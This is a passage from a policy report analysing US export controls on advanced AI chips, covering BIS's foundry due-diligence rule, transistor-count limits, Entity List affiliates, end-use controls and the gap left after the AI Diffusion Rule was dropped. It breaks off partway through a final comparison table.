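The data-center part of the presumption matters because 3A090 doesn't cover chips with a TPP below 4,800 if they are for other uses. Law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, cites this exemption as the reason the presumption is "a big deal". Without the presumption, a customer could say that its chip was for laptops, and the foundry might have no good way to check.

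The presumption doesn't apply to chips that a manufacturer has built into a controlled computer, so it mostly affects shipments from a foundry to a chip designer or an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT).

The foundry can rely on a data sheet or other statement from an "approved" or "authorized" designer showing that the chip is below the 3A090.a thresholds. BIS initially approved 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Taiwan's MediaTek. BIS hasn't vetted authorized designers individually, but they must be headquartered in Taiwan or a country in group A:1 or A:5, which include most close US partners. They can't be located in Macau or a D:5 country, or have an ultimate parent there, and must agree to give the foundry information for BIS.

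A foundry that packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, can overcome the presumption by attesting that the finished package has fewer transistors than a set limit.

An approved OSAT can make the same attestation for a chip it packages. BIS named 24 approved companies, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC.

The transistor limit rises over time for packages without high-bandwidth memory:

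| Date of shipment | With high-bandwidth memory | Without high-bandwidth memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| 2028 | Below 30 billion | Not stated |
| 2029 and later | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

BIS presumably meant the 35 billion limit to continue through 2028, but didn't write that into the rule. It also made a more serious slip in one paragraph, under which foundries presume control if the package is *below* the limits. This is the reverse of the preamble and of how the packaging routes work.

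To count the transistors, a company can multiply each die's area by the highest transistor density its manufacturing process allows. This may greatly overstate the true number, so in close cases the company can use design software to make a better estimate. It then adds up the counts for all the advanced logic dies in the package, so a customer can't avoid the limit by having four dies of 20 billion transistors each packaged together.

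A transistor count below the limit removes the presumption, but a chip that meets the 3A090.a thresholds is still a 3A090.a chip. BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a package below the limit would meet them, but that seems too confident. At the H100's efficiency, a chip with 29 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,700, more than a third of the H100's.

### Reports and approvals

Foundries must report to BIS every quarter on the controlled or presumptively controlled chips they make for authorized designers, but not on those they make for approved designers. Each report lists the designer, the products and the quantities sold. BIS put this duty on foundries because few of them can make such chips, while many companies design them.

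The foundry must also complete a form with 21 questions about the designer. Some are basic, such as whether the company lacks a website or has an invalid address. Others cover whether its senior managers overlap with those of a company on a US government screening list, whether the designer has ordered more chips than a company of its size should need, and whether it is paying too much. If the foundry answers "yes" to any question and can't resolve the concern, it must investigate further before going ahead. These questions could expose a crude shell company, but a well-funded one with a real office and staff could probably pass many of them.

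To be approved, a designer or OSAT has to describe its ownership, its planned chips and their intended uses, and agree to inspections by US officials. A committee of several US agencies then decides. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country can't apply.

BIS originally planned to let designers in favored countries count as authorized without applying only until April 13, 2026. From then on, a designer would have to apply for approval and would lose its authorized status 180 days after applying. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, 2026, to give companies more time to apply and the bureau more time to process applications.

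### A phone chip and an AI accelerator

Suppose a Chinese phone company orders a processor from TSMC in 2025. The die covers 110 square millimeters, on a process that fits at most 200 million transistors into each square millimeter. The designer is neither approved nor authorized, so its own data sheet isn't enough. But the transistor count is easy to check:

**110 × 200 million = 22 billion transistors**

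If TSMC packages the chip in Taiwan, it can attest that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. It can also send the die to an approved outsourced packaging and testing company (OSAT) and rely on that company's attestation. Either attestation removes the presumption that the chip is a restricted AI chip, so TSMC doesn't need an AI chip license to make a phone processor for a Chinese buyer.

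Now take an order like Sophgo's, for a die of about 665 square millimeters on a 7-nanometer process that fits roughly 90 million transistors into each square millimeter:

**665 × 90 million = about 60 billion transistors**

That is twice the limit, and the higher limits of later years wouldn't apply because the finished processor has high-bandwidth memory. Sophgo could not have been an approved or authorized designer because it is based in China. TSMC would have had to treat the die as a 3A090.a chip and apply for a license to send it to China, and the application would have faced a presumption of denial.

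The January 2025 rule would have stopped the Sophgo order if TSMC had followed it. But by this method of counting, the die also exceeded the 50 billion transistors in BIS's 2023 warning sign, so TSMC might already have had reason to investigate if it knew about the memory. The 2025 rule added a requirement that chipmakers assume a chip is restricted when they can't trust the customer's account of it.

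A data sheet from an approved designer such as Nvidia doesn't exempt an accelerator from the license requirements for 3A090.a, because it would show that the chip exceeds the thresholds. TSMC must follow those requirements, although some shipments within the manufacturing process qualify for a license exception.

### What was left after May 2025

BIS had published the foundry rule separately from the AI Diffusion Rule, and did not say in May 2025 that it would stop enforcing the foundry rule. Its extension of the authorized-designer deadline in April 2026 is good evidence that it still considered the rule in force. BIS estimated that the extension would lead to 20 more approved designers.

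The foundry rule's presumption determines how a foundry classifies a chip, but doesn't itself require a license. In January 2025, the license requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide paragraph, which BIS said the presumption "works in conjunction with." Under BIS's policy of not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, TSMC could presume that a die for a Malaysian designer was an advanced AI chip, but BIS wouldn't be enforcing any license requirement for it.

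The effect depended on who ordered the die. This table covers cases where the designer is neither approved nor authorized, the finished package would exceed the transistor limit, and the foundry ships the die to the designer.

| Designer | License under the January 2025 rules | License under BIS's later position |
|---|---|---|
| Company in China | Needed | Needed |
| Chinese-owned company in Malaysia | Needed | Needed, as BIS confirmed in May 2026 |
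| Company in Malaysia that hides its Chinese parent | Needed | Needed, but the foundry might not know |
| Malaysian-owned company | Needed, except for small quantities | Requirement not enforced |

John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked BIS to clarify that the rule "remains in effect". He wrote in the committee's *AI Chipmaker End User Restrictions Undermined by Loopholes* that the May 2025 announcement had made it unclear whether foundries like TSMC could export unpackaged advanced dies to non-approved designers outside China. His concern was reasonable, because the rule depended most on the worldwide paragraph for those shipments.

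### Could Chinese designers lawfully order AI chips from TSMC?

After BIS confirmed in May 2026 that Chinese-owned buyers abroad still needed licenses, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, objected that BIS had not said whether it was enforcing the foundry rule. According to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole*, this meant that Chinese companies could buy manufacturing capacity from TSMC for their own AI chips.

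Throughout this period, TSMC needed a license to send a 3A090.a chip to an openly Chinese company in China. Before May 31, 2026, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia had a better argument that no license was needed, because of confusion over the headquarters test. But BIS's guidance covered top-tier chips for such companies and made no exception for chips they had designed themselves. If the subsidiary could not overcome the presumption that its die was a 3A090.a chip, TSMC had to treat it as one.

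Under the 2022 rule on chip designs, a Chinese designer might also have needed a license to send its design to TSMC. Reuters reported that BIS had sent TSMC a letter in November 2024 ordering it to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. The designer would also have had trouble finding capacity, since TSMC's most advanced processes were reportedly sold out through 2028.

The critics were right that losing the worldwide paragraph would help disguised buyers. Under that paragraph, the foundry needed a license or an exception for a suspicious die no matter who owned the designer, so a shell company gained little by hiding its Chinese parent. Without it, a shell company that hid its parent could get the die shipped without a license. TSMC would still be required to have one, but it might not find out until someone took apart a Huawei processor and found the die.

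A company with no Chinese parent could also have lawfully ordered AI chips and rented out their computing power to Chinese customers. But it would have needed its own chip design and a production slot at TSMC, even though it could buy Nvidia chips in the same country without a license. So the foundry loophole was probably less useful for getting computing power than the gaps in the controls on finished chips, except to a company like Huawei that already had a design and wanted dies for its own processors.

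### What the industry wanted changed

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents most of the US chip industry, asked for several changes in comments filed in March 2025. SIA (2025) argued that BIS had covered far too many ordinary chips, and made these requests:

- **Exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors.** SIA considered them unlikely to be used for AI training. If BIS was worried about high-bandwidth memory, it could limit the exemption to chips without that memory or an equivalent capability, such as direct links between dies.
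- **Exempt multi-project wafers.** Several designers share one of these wafers to make prototypes cheaply, usually a few hundred dies of each design. SIA suggested a cap of 600 dies or 10 wafers per customer as a fallback.
- **Exempt test chips** that a foundry makes to check its own process and gets back after packaging.
- **Leave out "dummy" transistors.** These do no computing, and designers add them so that the manufacturing steps work evenly across the die.
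- **Extend a parent company's approval to its subsidiaries.** SIA warned that foreign competitors would otherwise take their business.

The exemption for prototypes would have carried little risk. A customer would need thousands of batches of 600 dies to match what Huawei obtained through Sophgo. A blanket exemption for dies with fewer than 10 billion transistors is harder to defend, because an OSAT could combine ten small dies into one large processor, which BIS was trying to prevent. SIA's narrower version, which excludes direct links between dies, would be safer.

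SIA also found a practical problem with the approved-OSAT route. A foundry needs the OSAT's attestation before it can ship the wafers, but the OSAT can't inspect the finished package until it has received the wafers and packaged the chips, so it can only attest to the planned design. This weakens the safeguard, since the plan may come from the same customer whose word BIS didn't want foundries to accept. SIA wanted BIS to drop the attestation for shipments to approved OSATs, which would have reduced the paperwork but left this weakness in place.

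BIS made none of these changes when it amended the rule in April 2026. It changed only the date.

### The November 2026 changes

On November 19, 2026, BIS made the rule stricter for designers in higher-risk countries. They can no longer rely on a transistor count, whether it comes from the foundry or from an approved OSAT, according to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in a South Korean trade newspaper. The change applies to designers that are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, any of the following:

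- Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5;
- Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, the five countries that BIS added to its license list in the same rule.

| Route | Most designers | Designers covered by the change |
|---|---|---|
| Statement from an approved or authorized designer | Available if the designer qualifies | Available if the designer qualifies |
| Transistor count by the foundry that packages the chip | Available | Closed |
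| Transistor count by an approved OSAT | Available | Closed |

The stated purpose of the change was to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips in pieces small enough to stay under the limit. This was a weakness in the original rule because a chip with 29 billion transistors can be quite a capable AI processor, and a data center can connect thousands of them.

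The change has a much broader effect on Chinese companies because Chinese designers can't apply for approved status, while Malaysian and Singaporean designers still can. TSMC would have to presume that the 22-billion-transistor phone processor in the earlier example was a data-center AI chip, even if TSMC packaged it and counted the transistors itself. All three routes would be closed, so TSMC would need a license. Read this way, the rule restricts foreign production of ordinary advanced chips for China as well as AI accelerators. Morrison Foerster expected the new regulation as a whole to have "major implications for a broad set of industries".

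The rule will also hurt companies in friendly countries. Six of the 24 approved OSATs are South Korean, and there is reported concern that they and Samsung's foundry business would suffer. South Korean packagers can still handle chips for designers in South Korea, Japan or the United States, so the damage depends on how much of their work comes from China and the other listed countries. Smaller designers without approved status had been the main users of the transistor-count routes.

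The November rule also settled where the presumption leads to a license requirement. Malaysia is now on the license list, so a foundry needs a license if it can't overcome the presumption for an unlisted designer there. The Philippines isn't on the list, so the presumption still doesn't lead to a destination-based license requirement for a locally owned designer there.

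## Whom did the Entity List and the end-use rules still block?

The Entity List restricted sales to named companies such as Huawei, often for almost any American product. The end-use rules applied to any buyer that the seller knew to be working on weapons of mass destruction, military intelligence or certain supercomputers. Both stayed in force after BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, but buyers could get around them. A listed company could often buy through an unlisted subsidiary, and the end-use rules depended on what the seller knew. BIS issued a rule to address the subsidiary problem in September 2025, then suspended it six weeks later.

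### What a listing does

An Entity List entry applies to a particular company, whereas country controls depend on the product and its destination. If a listed company is the buyer, the end user or an intermediary, the seller needs a license for whatever that company's entry covers. Many entries cover everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary office computers. Sellers can rarely use license exceptions, and BIS (2025) describes its policy on applications as "generally a presumption of denial".

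Some entries are less strict. When BIS added SMIC, China's largest foundry, to the Entity List in 2020, it applied a presumption of denial only to items uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nanometers or below. It reviewed other license applications case by case.

BIS can add a company to the Entity List without showing that it broke the law. According to BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), the agency needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides. According to BIS's *Control Policy* (2024), the committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. A single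 department can therefore block a removal unless more senior officials or the President overrule it.

### Goods made abroad for listed companies

An ordinary Entity List entry covers only goods subject to the EAR, and many foreign-made chips are not. BIS adds a footnote to some companies' entries to bring more foreign-made goods under US control. BIS dates the license requirement in footnote 1 to August 2020, and later added similar footnotes for other companies.

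| Footnote | Date | Foreign-made goods covered | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2020 | Products of a wide range of US electronics, computer and telecoms technology | Huawei and its listed affiliates |
| 4 | October 2022 | A similar range, plus products of US encryption technology | Supercomputer and AI chip companies, such as Phytium and Biren |
| 5 | December 2024 | Chipmaking equipment, including machines that merely contain a chip made with US technology | Chip factories, including several of SMIC's |

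Footnote 1 has no minimum performance level, unlike the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. A Taiwanese factory that makes a simple Bluetooth chip on American equipment needs a license to sell it to Huawei. Under BIS's published text, it also needs a license to sell the chip to an unlisted headphone maker if the factory knows Huawei has ordered the headphones.

This second condition matters for sales through front companies. It applied to the dies that TSMC made for Huawei through Sophgo, even though Sophgo wasn't on the list at the time. But the seller must have "knowledge" of Huawei's role, which front companies are set up to hide.

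### Who is on the list

BIS created the Entity List in 1997 to deal with nuclear proliferation. Since 2019 it has used the list against much of China's AI and chip industry, for several reasons.

| Date | Company | Business | BIS's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Huawei | Telecoms equipment, phones, AI chips | Alleged violations of US sanctions on Iran |
| June 2019 | Sugon, Hygon | Supercomputers, processors | Supercomputers for military use |
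| October 2019 | SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu, iFlytek, Hikvision | Image and speech recognition, cameras | Surveillance and repression of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang |
| December 2020 | SMIC | Chip foundry | Ties to China's military industry |
| April 2021 | Phytium | Processors | Supercomputers for the military |
| December 2022 | Cambricon | AI chips | Close ties to bodies that support the military |
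| December 2022 | YMTC | Memory chips | Risk of supplying Huawei and Hikvision |
| March 2023 | Inspur Group | Servers | Buying American goods for military modernization |
| October 2023 | Biren, Moore Threads | AI chips, graphics chips | Development of advanced computing chips |
| January 2025 | Zhipu AI | Language models | AI research that supports military modernization |
| January 2025 | Sophgo | Chip design | Support for China's own advanced chip production |
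| March 2025 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Inspur subsidiaries | AI research, servers | AI and supercomputing for buyers with military ties |

In *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the law firm Cleary Gottlieb took the March 2025 listings as a sign that the second Trump administration would keep targeting these industries.

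The Entity List covers most of China's leading AI chip designers but leaves out some of the biggest buyers of AI chips. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu can't have been on it when BIS approved H200s for them in 2026, because the January 2026 rule excludes companies on the list. For these buyers, the main restriction was the license requirement for China.

### The unlisted subsidiary

Until September 2025, a listing covered the named company and any branch in the same country that was not legally separate from it. To cover a separately incorporated subsidiary, BIS had to list it by name. A listed company could set up a new subsidiary much faster than a committee of four or five departments could identify it, vote on it and publish a rule.

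BIS tried to keep up by repeatedly adding affiliates to the Entity List. It listed 68 Huawei affiliates along with the parent in May 2019, 46 more that August and another 38 in August 2020, for a total of 152 affiliates. In the Affiliates Rule, BIS acknowledged that it had often published such additions and that listed companies could still create new subsidiaries to avoid them.

The data vendor Kharon gives the example of Haucore, a subsidiary of Inspur. Before BIS listed it, Haucore bought advanced components from Western companies and sold finished products to China's defense sector. In 2021 it supplied a laser diode to part of China's nuclear weapons research academy, which was on the list. An unlisted company can therefore supply a listed one, but this sale didn't depend on the ownership loophole, because Inspur wasn't listed until 2023.

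The loophole was much smaller for top-tier AI chips. An unlisted subsidiary in China needed a license because of its location, and a subsidiary elsewhere usually needed one because of the headquarters test. The loophole mattered more for products outside the AI chip rules, such as ordinary processors, networking equipment and server parts.

### The Affiliates Rule

BIS published the Affiliates Rule on September 30, 2025, a day after it took effect. The rule extended a company's Entity List restrictions to any foreign business in which one or more listed companies owned at least 50%. BIS borrowed this standard from the Treasury Department, which has long used it for financial sanctions. There were four main parts:

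- **Shares add up.** Two listed companies with 25% each would trigger the rule.
- **Ownership carries down the chain.** If the rule covered a company, it also covered any company in which that company owned at least half.
- **The strictest terms apply.** If the listed owners had different license requirements, the seller had to follow the toughest.
- **Sellers have to find out.** A seller who knew that a listed company owned part of a buyer, but couldn't establish how much, had to resolve the question, get a license or find an applicable exception.

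BIS warned that sellers could be liable even if they didn't know about the ownership, and treated a significant minority stake or shared board members as a warning sign that called for more checks. Compliance became harder because sellers could no longer rely on searching the government's list of names. Private databases help, but many Chinese companies don't publish their full ownership.

The ownership calculation can produce odd results. In an example from BIS, two listed companies, A and B, own 35% and 15% of company C, which isn't listed. Company C owns half of company D. The listed companies' combined economic stake in D is therefore:

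**50% × (35% + 15%) = 25%**

The rule still covers D because it covers C, which owns half of D. If A owns 49% of another company, E, and no other listed company has a stake in E, the rule doesn't cover E, even though A's stake is almost twice A and B's combined stake in D.

Suppose each company wants to buy American power supplies for its servers. The power supplies aren't on the Commerce Control List, but Company A's Entity List entry requires a license for everything subject to the EAR.

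| Buyer | Listed companies' economic stake | Rule in force, September 29 to November 9, 2025 | Rule suspended, from November 10, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own branch in the same country | 100% | License needed | License needed |
| Company C | 50% | License needed | Not needed because of ownership |
| Company D | 25% | License needed | Not needed because of ownership |
| Company E | 49% | Not needed, but the seller must investigate | Not needed because of ownership |

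B's entry requires a license only for goods on the Commerce Control List, so B could have bought the power supplies without one. C and D would have needed a license because A's stricter terms applied to them. A temporary license allowed certain sales to unlisted affiliates until November 28, so some sellers never had to follow the full rule before BIS suspended it.

Even during the suspension, a seller needs a license if it knows that C will pass the power supplies to A. A sale to C or D may also need a license because of the product, the country or the end use.

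### Two suspensions

The suspension followed a trade agreement with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced it first, and the White House confirmed it in a fact sheet on November 1, 2025, according to Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Department of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule* (2025). BIS also removed several entries for China from the Entity List that week.

This time, BIS formally suspended the changes rather than only promising not to enforce them. Its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) took them out of force through November 9, 2026, and scheduled them to return the next day. But in April 2026, the copy of the foreign direct product rules on BIS's website still included the suspended ownership text, so an exporter could easily have mistaken it for current law.

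BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), released on November 5, postponed the return of the restrictions from November 10, 2026, to January 10, 2027. BIS gave no reason for the delay and said it would consider public comments on the original rule in later rulemaking.

In September 2025, BIS concluded that the old standard was "not sufficient to adequately protect" US interests. When it returned to that standard six weeks later, it did not claim that the risk had fallen, so the decision was evidently about trade. BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would mean 245 fewer license applications. That small number probably understates the rule's effect, because many sellers would have given up a sale rather than apply under a presumption of denial.

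### Controls on what the buyer does

The end-use controls in part 744 of the EAR can apply to companies that BIS has never listed. These are the main ones for AI chips, based largely on the summary by BIS:

| End use | Where it applies | Goods covered |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, missiles, chemical and biological weapons | Much of the world, with some exemptions for close allies | Anything subject to the EAR |
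| Military intelligence | China, Russia, Burma, Venezuela and the most heavily restricted countries, such as Iran | Anything subject to the EAR |
| Other military uses | China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua, Venezuela | A list that includes many ordinary chips and computers |
| Other military uses | Russia, Belarus | Anything subject to the EAR |
| Supercomputers | D:5 countries and Macau | Specified chips, computers and related goods |

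An AI chip below the performance thresholds can still need a license if the buyer is a Chinese military body. Separate rules stop Americans from supporting weapons programs and some military-intelligence work, even if they supply only services and no American goods are involved.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the supercomputer control in 2022 because China was rapidly developing exascale machines, which can do at least a billion billion calculations per second. No license exception applies, and BIS presumes denial for D:5 countries and Macau. Under the March 2024 version, BIS could also tell a company that a particular sale needed a license because of an "unacceptable risk" that the goods would end up in a supercomputer. Nvidia reported almost the same reason for the H20 letter it received in April 2025, so BIS probably used this power.

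### What counts as "knowledge"

Most end-use controls apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. The EAR's definition covers both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". The government can infer that awareness if a seller consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. This standard has been in the EAR since 1996 and resembles the one in US anti-bribery law, according to Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University law blog.

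Suppose a cloud company in Singapore orders 5,000 AI chips and its emails mention a customer in Chinese military intelligence. A seller that ignores the emails counts as having knowledge under the rules, as does one that tells its staff not to ask about customers. The rules don't treat a seller as having knowledge if it makes reasonable checks and is told convincing lies.

The rules are hardest to enforce in the last case, because a military body can rent the same chips as a commercial customer under a false name. On May 13, 2025, BIS issued three guidance documents that made it harder for companies to claim ignorance.

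### Warning signs of smuggling

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) was the least controversial document. It lists 11 warning signs and seven recommended checks. Most of the warning signs are common sense, such as a large order to a home address, a freight forwarder as the final recipient, or a data center that can't show it has enough electricity. BIS also recommended site visits or independent audits, and extra scrutiny of data centers of 10 megawatts or more. Ten megawatts can power about 7,000 H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the server and cooling.

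This document mostly restated what a careful exporter already had to do. It also described exports to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 as requiring a license, which is good evidence that BIS still considered the older country list in force on the day it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule.

Some of the warning signs are too broad to be very useful. One applies to customers that received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, and another applies to customers that did but have since received many more. The AI boom began in late 2022, so nearly every growing data center company fits one or the other.

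BIS also expected slightly more from cloud companies than existing law required. If a cloud company failed to confirm that none of its users had headquarters in China, BIS treated that as a warning sign, even though the EAR did not generally forbid renting computing power to Chinese customers.

### Training AI models for Chinese companies

In a second document, a policy statement on AI training, BIS (2025) described three activities that may need a license:

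- selling advanced AI chips to a cloud company that will use them to train models for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau;
- changing the user or use of chips that a cloud company already has, so that they train such models;
- helping with the training, if the person helping is American.

A license is needed only if there is knowledge that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Read literally, the statement doesn't prevent a cloud company from training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer.

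The prohibitions were already in part 744, but BIS stretched them by stating that access to chips for AI training had the "potential" to support weapons and military intelligence in all D:5 countries. The law firm Miller & Chevalier wrote in its *Trade Compliance Flash* that this put cloud companies on notice and might let BIS treat some of them as having knowledge. That alone would be a weak basis for a case, since a general warning about China gives a company little information about a particular customer. The case would be much stronger if the company had also ignored specific warning signs.

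BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that *could* support these uses, even if the companies hadn't violated the EAR. BIS already had this power, because a listing doesn't require a violation. The threat may have mattered more than the legal argument. Crowell & Moring compared it to a secondary sanction, which penalizes foreigners for doing business with a target of US sanctions.

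### Huawei's Ascend chips

BIS read the law most broadly in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), which warned that anyone in the world who used Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D without BIS's permission risked prosecution. The warning also covered any other chip that met the 3A090 thresholds and came from a company based in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent was based there.

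BIS reasoned that General Prohibition 10 covered these chips because making them normally requires several licenses, at least one of which was probably missing:

1. The designer needs a license to send the design to a factory.
2. The factory needs a license to send the finished chip back to the designer or seller.
3. Anyone involved may need a license if a company with footnote 1 or 4, such as Huawei, takes part.

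BIS told buyers to ask their suppliers for proof of the licenses.

Each step was based on existing rules. The presumption that a whole class of chips was illegal was new, and Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* called it the first warning of its kind. The EAR's definition of knowledge also uses the phrase "high probability." Morrison Foerster argued that BIS was in effect passing its own knowledge on to industry. In *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025), Peter Lichtenbaum similarly described the guidance as notice to companies in the United States and abroad. A company that bought an Ascend chip afterward would find it hard to plead ignorance.

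The presumption is strong for the 910B, since TechInsights found a TSMC-made die in one and Huawei has been under footnote 1 since 2020. It is weaker for chips from companies that BIS didn't name, because BIS cited no specific violation and a designer might have obtained a license. In court, the government would still have to prove that a violation occurred.

BIS's press release first stated that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. BIS then changed this to a warning about the "risks" of using them, apparently after realizing that it had gone too far. The change may have made little practical difference. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* told clients that the guidance amounted to a ban on using, selling, financing or servicing the three Ascend chips, and that the license exceptions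 for AI chips wouldn't help.

BIS has little power to stop a data center in China from using Huawei's chips. The guidance is a much greater deterrent to a bank or cloud company that does business in the United States. BIS made one exception, promising not to pursue anyone who obtained a chip solely to test it or take it apart.

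## What could be exported without a license after May 2025?

After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a company could ship any number of top-tier AI chips to locally owned buyers in about 130 countries without a license. The rule's conditions on data center security and location also no longer applied, and a Chinese company that couldn't buy the chips could still rent them. In this report, "the gap" means the exports and uses of advanced AI chips that the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled but the surviving rules did not.

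### What the law no longer covered

Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) noted that BIS kept enforcing the worldwide license requirement for the older country groups. BIS also kept enforcing it for Chinese-owned buyers elsewhere. The table compares these surviving rules with the full text of the AI Diffusion Rule, reproduced as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies.

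| Subject | AI Diffusion Rule | Surviving rules |
|---|---|---|
| Top-tier chips for a local buyer in India, Poland or another middle-group country outside the older country list | License, or an exception for small orders | No license |
| Top-tier chips for a local buyer in a favored country, such as Japan | License exception, with a certificate from the buyer | No license or certificate |
| Overseas data centers of US cloud companies | Limits on the share of chips in each place | No limits |
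| Security and reporting at large data centers | Detailed conditions for approved operators | Only what an individual license required |
| Renting out chips to train the largest closed models | Many operators needed BIS's permission if the customer came from outside the favored group | No permission needed, apart from end-use controls |
| Weights of the largest closed models | License worldwide | No license, apart from the Entity List and end-use controls |

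The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licenses for some exports even to favored countries. Its exception there covered only companies based in the favored group, so an Indian or Swiss company would have needed a license for a large order for its data center in Germany. BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of approval.

After BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a US developer could generally send its model weights without a license, even to a company in China, unless the Entity List or an end-use control applied. Under the rule, BIS would have presumed denial of licenses to send the weights of the largest closed models to recipients outside a favored group of countries. The rule exempted closed models trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best openly published model, so the control would have loosened as open models improved. Few developers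 would want to give a rival their most valuable asset, so it mattered more in practice that dropping the rule also removed a requirement for companies storing such weights outside the favored countries to use secure data centers.

Some shipments to countries on the older list didn't need a license either. The AI Diffusion Rule had created the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception, which let private companies receive chips to build servers for customers outside Macau and the D:5 countries. A Taiwanese company could use it for a server factory in Vietnam. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS referred exporters to a list of license exceptions that included this one, and Morrison Foerster noted that BIS kept it when it repealed most of the rule. Exporters therefore had good reason to think it was available in between.

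### The caps and the exempt orders

Small buyers would have avoided most of the AI Diffusion Rule's licensing. BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* let each buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. Companies with the same ultimate parent shared one limit. The exporter had to send BIS a certificate from the buyer and give advance notice of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. Companies with a parent in Macau or a D:5 country couldn't use the exception.

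Larger orders counted toward the country cap unless BIS had approved the data center operator. Approved operators had a separate allowance in each country. The table converts these limits into numbers of chips, using 15,824 TPP for an H100 and about 36,000 for a B200.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 |
| Ordinary licenses, per country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 22,000 |
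| The same, if the country's government gave assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| Approved operator from outside the favored group, per country, by the end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| The same operator, by the end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 | 119,000 |
| The same operator, in 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 141,000 |

The operator limits are cumulative, although Steptoe (2025), a law firm's summary, reads as if an operator could buy up to the limit each year. The firm thought BIS had set the limits to keep data centers in these countries at least a year behind what the most advanced AI models needed.

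Cloud companies based in the favored group could apply for a broader approval that covered many countries at once. BIS would then have limited where they put their chips:

- no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the favored countries;
- no more than 7% in any single country outside that group;
- for US companies, at least half in the United States.

A US company with the equivalent of 1 million H100s could therefore have placed up to 70,000 in Malaysia and up to 250,000 across all the less favored countries combined. It would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States.

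Approved operators also had to meet a security standard that the US government uses for its own sensitive cloud data and undergo a yearly outside audit. Server rooms couldn't have windows, for example, and each site needed either constant guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to tell BIS twice a year how many advanced chips they had and where. Those from outside the favored group also had to submit a list of their customers. All operators had to end their dependence on advanced AI chips and networking equipment made by Chinese companies.

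### Which countries were free to buy

The United Nations has 193 members. One is the United States, and another 17 were in the favored group, whose eighteenth partner, Taiwan, isn't a UN member. The older license list had 46 entries, of which 45 are UN members and the other is Macau. The number of countries that the AI Diffusion Rule would have put under the middle-group restrictions, and that needed no license for local buyers after May 2025, is therefore:

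**193 − 1 − 17 − 45 = 130**

A few territories and states outside the UN were in the same position, as were the 17 of 27 European Union members that were not in the favored group.

Most of the 130 countries would have noticed little difference, since few of their companies wanted more than 1,700 H100s a year. The change mattered for the countries where someone planned to build large data centers:

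- **India.** Google announced an AI hub in Visakhapatnam costing about $15 billion.
- **Malaysia.** Oracle planned to invest more than $6.5 billion in cloud and AI services.
- **Thailand and Indonesia.** Amazon planned to spend about $5 billion in Thailand, and Microsoft $1.7 billion in Indonesia.
- **Brazil.** Microsoft announced $2.7 billion for cloud and AI infrastructure.
- **Portugal.** Microsoft planned to spend about $10 billion at a data center site in Sines.

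Singapore, Israel, Switzerland and Poland also had sizable data center industries or plans. Only part of this money was for AI chips, and some of the companies had made their plans before the AI Diffusion Rule came out.

### One cluster, three possible owners

Suppose a company wants to put 60,000 H100s in a data center in Malaysia. Their combined performance is:

**60,000 × 15,824 = 949 million TPP**

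This is 20% more than the basic cap for the whole country. Buying the chips through the small-order exception would take 36 years.

| Owner | AI Diffusion Rule | Surviving rules |
|---|---|---|
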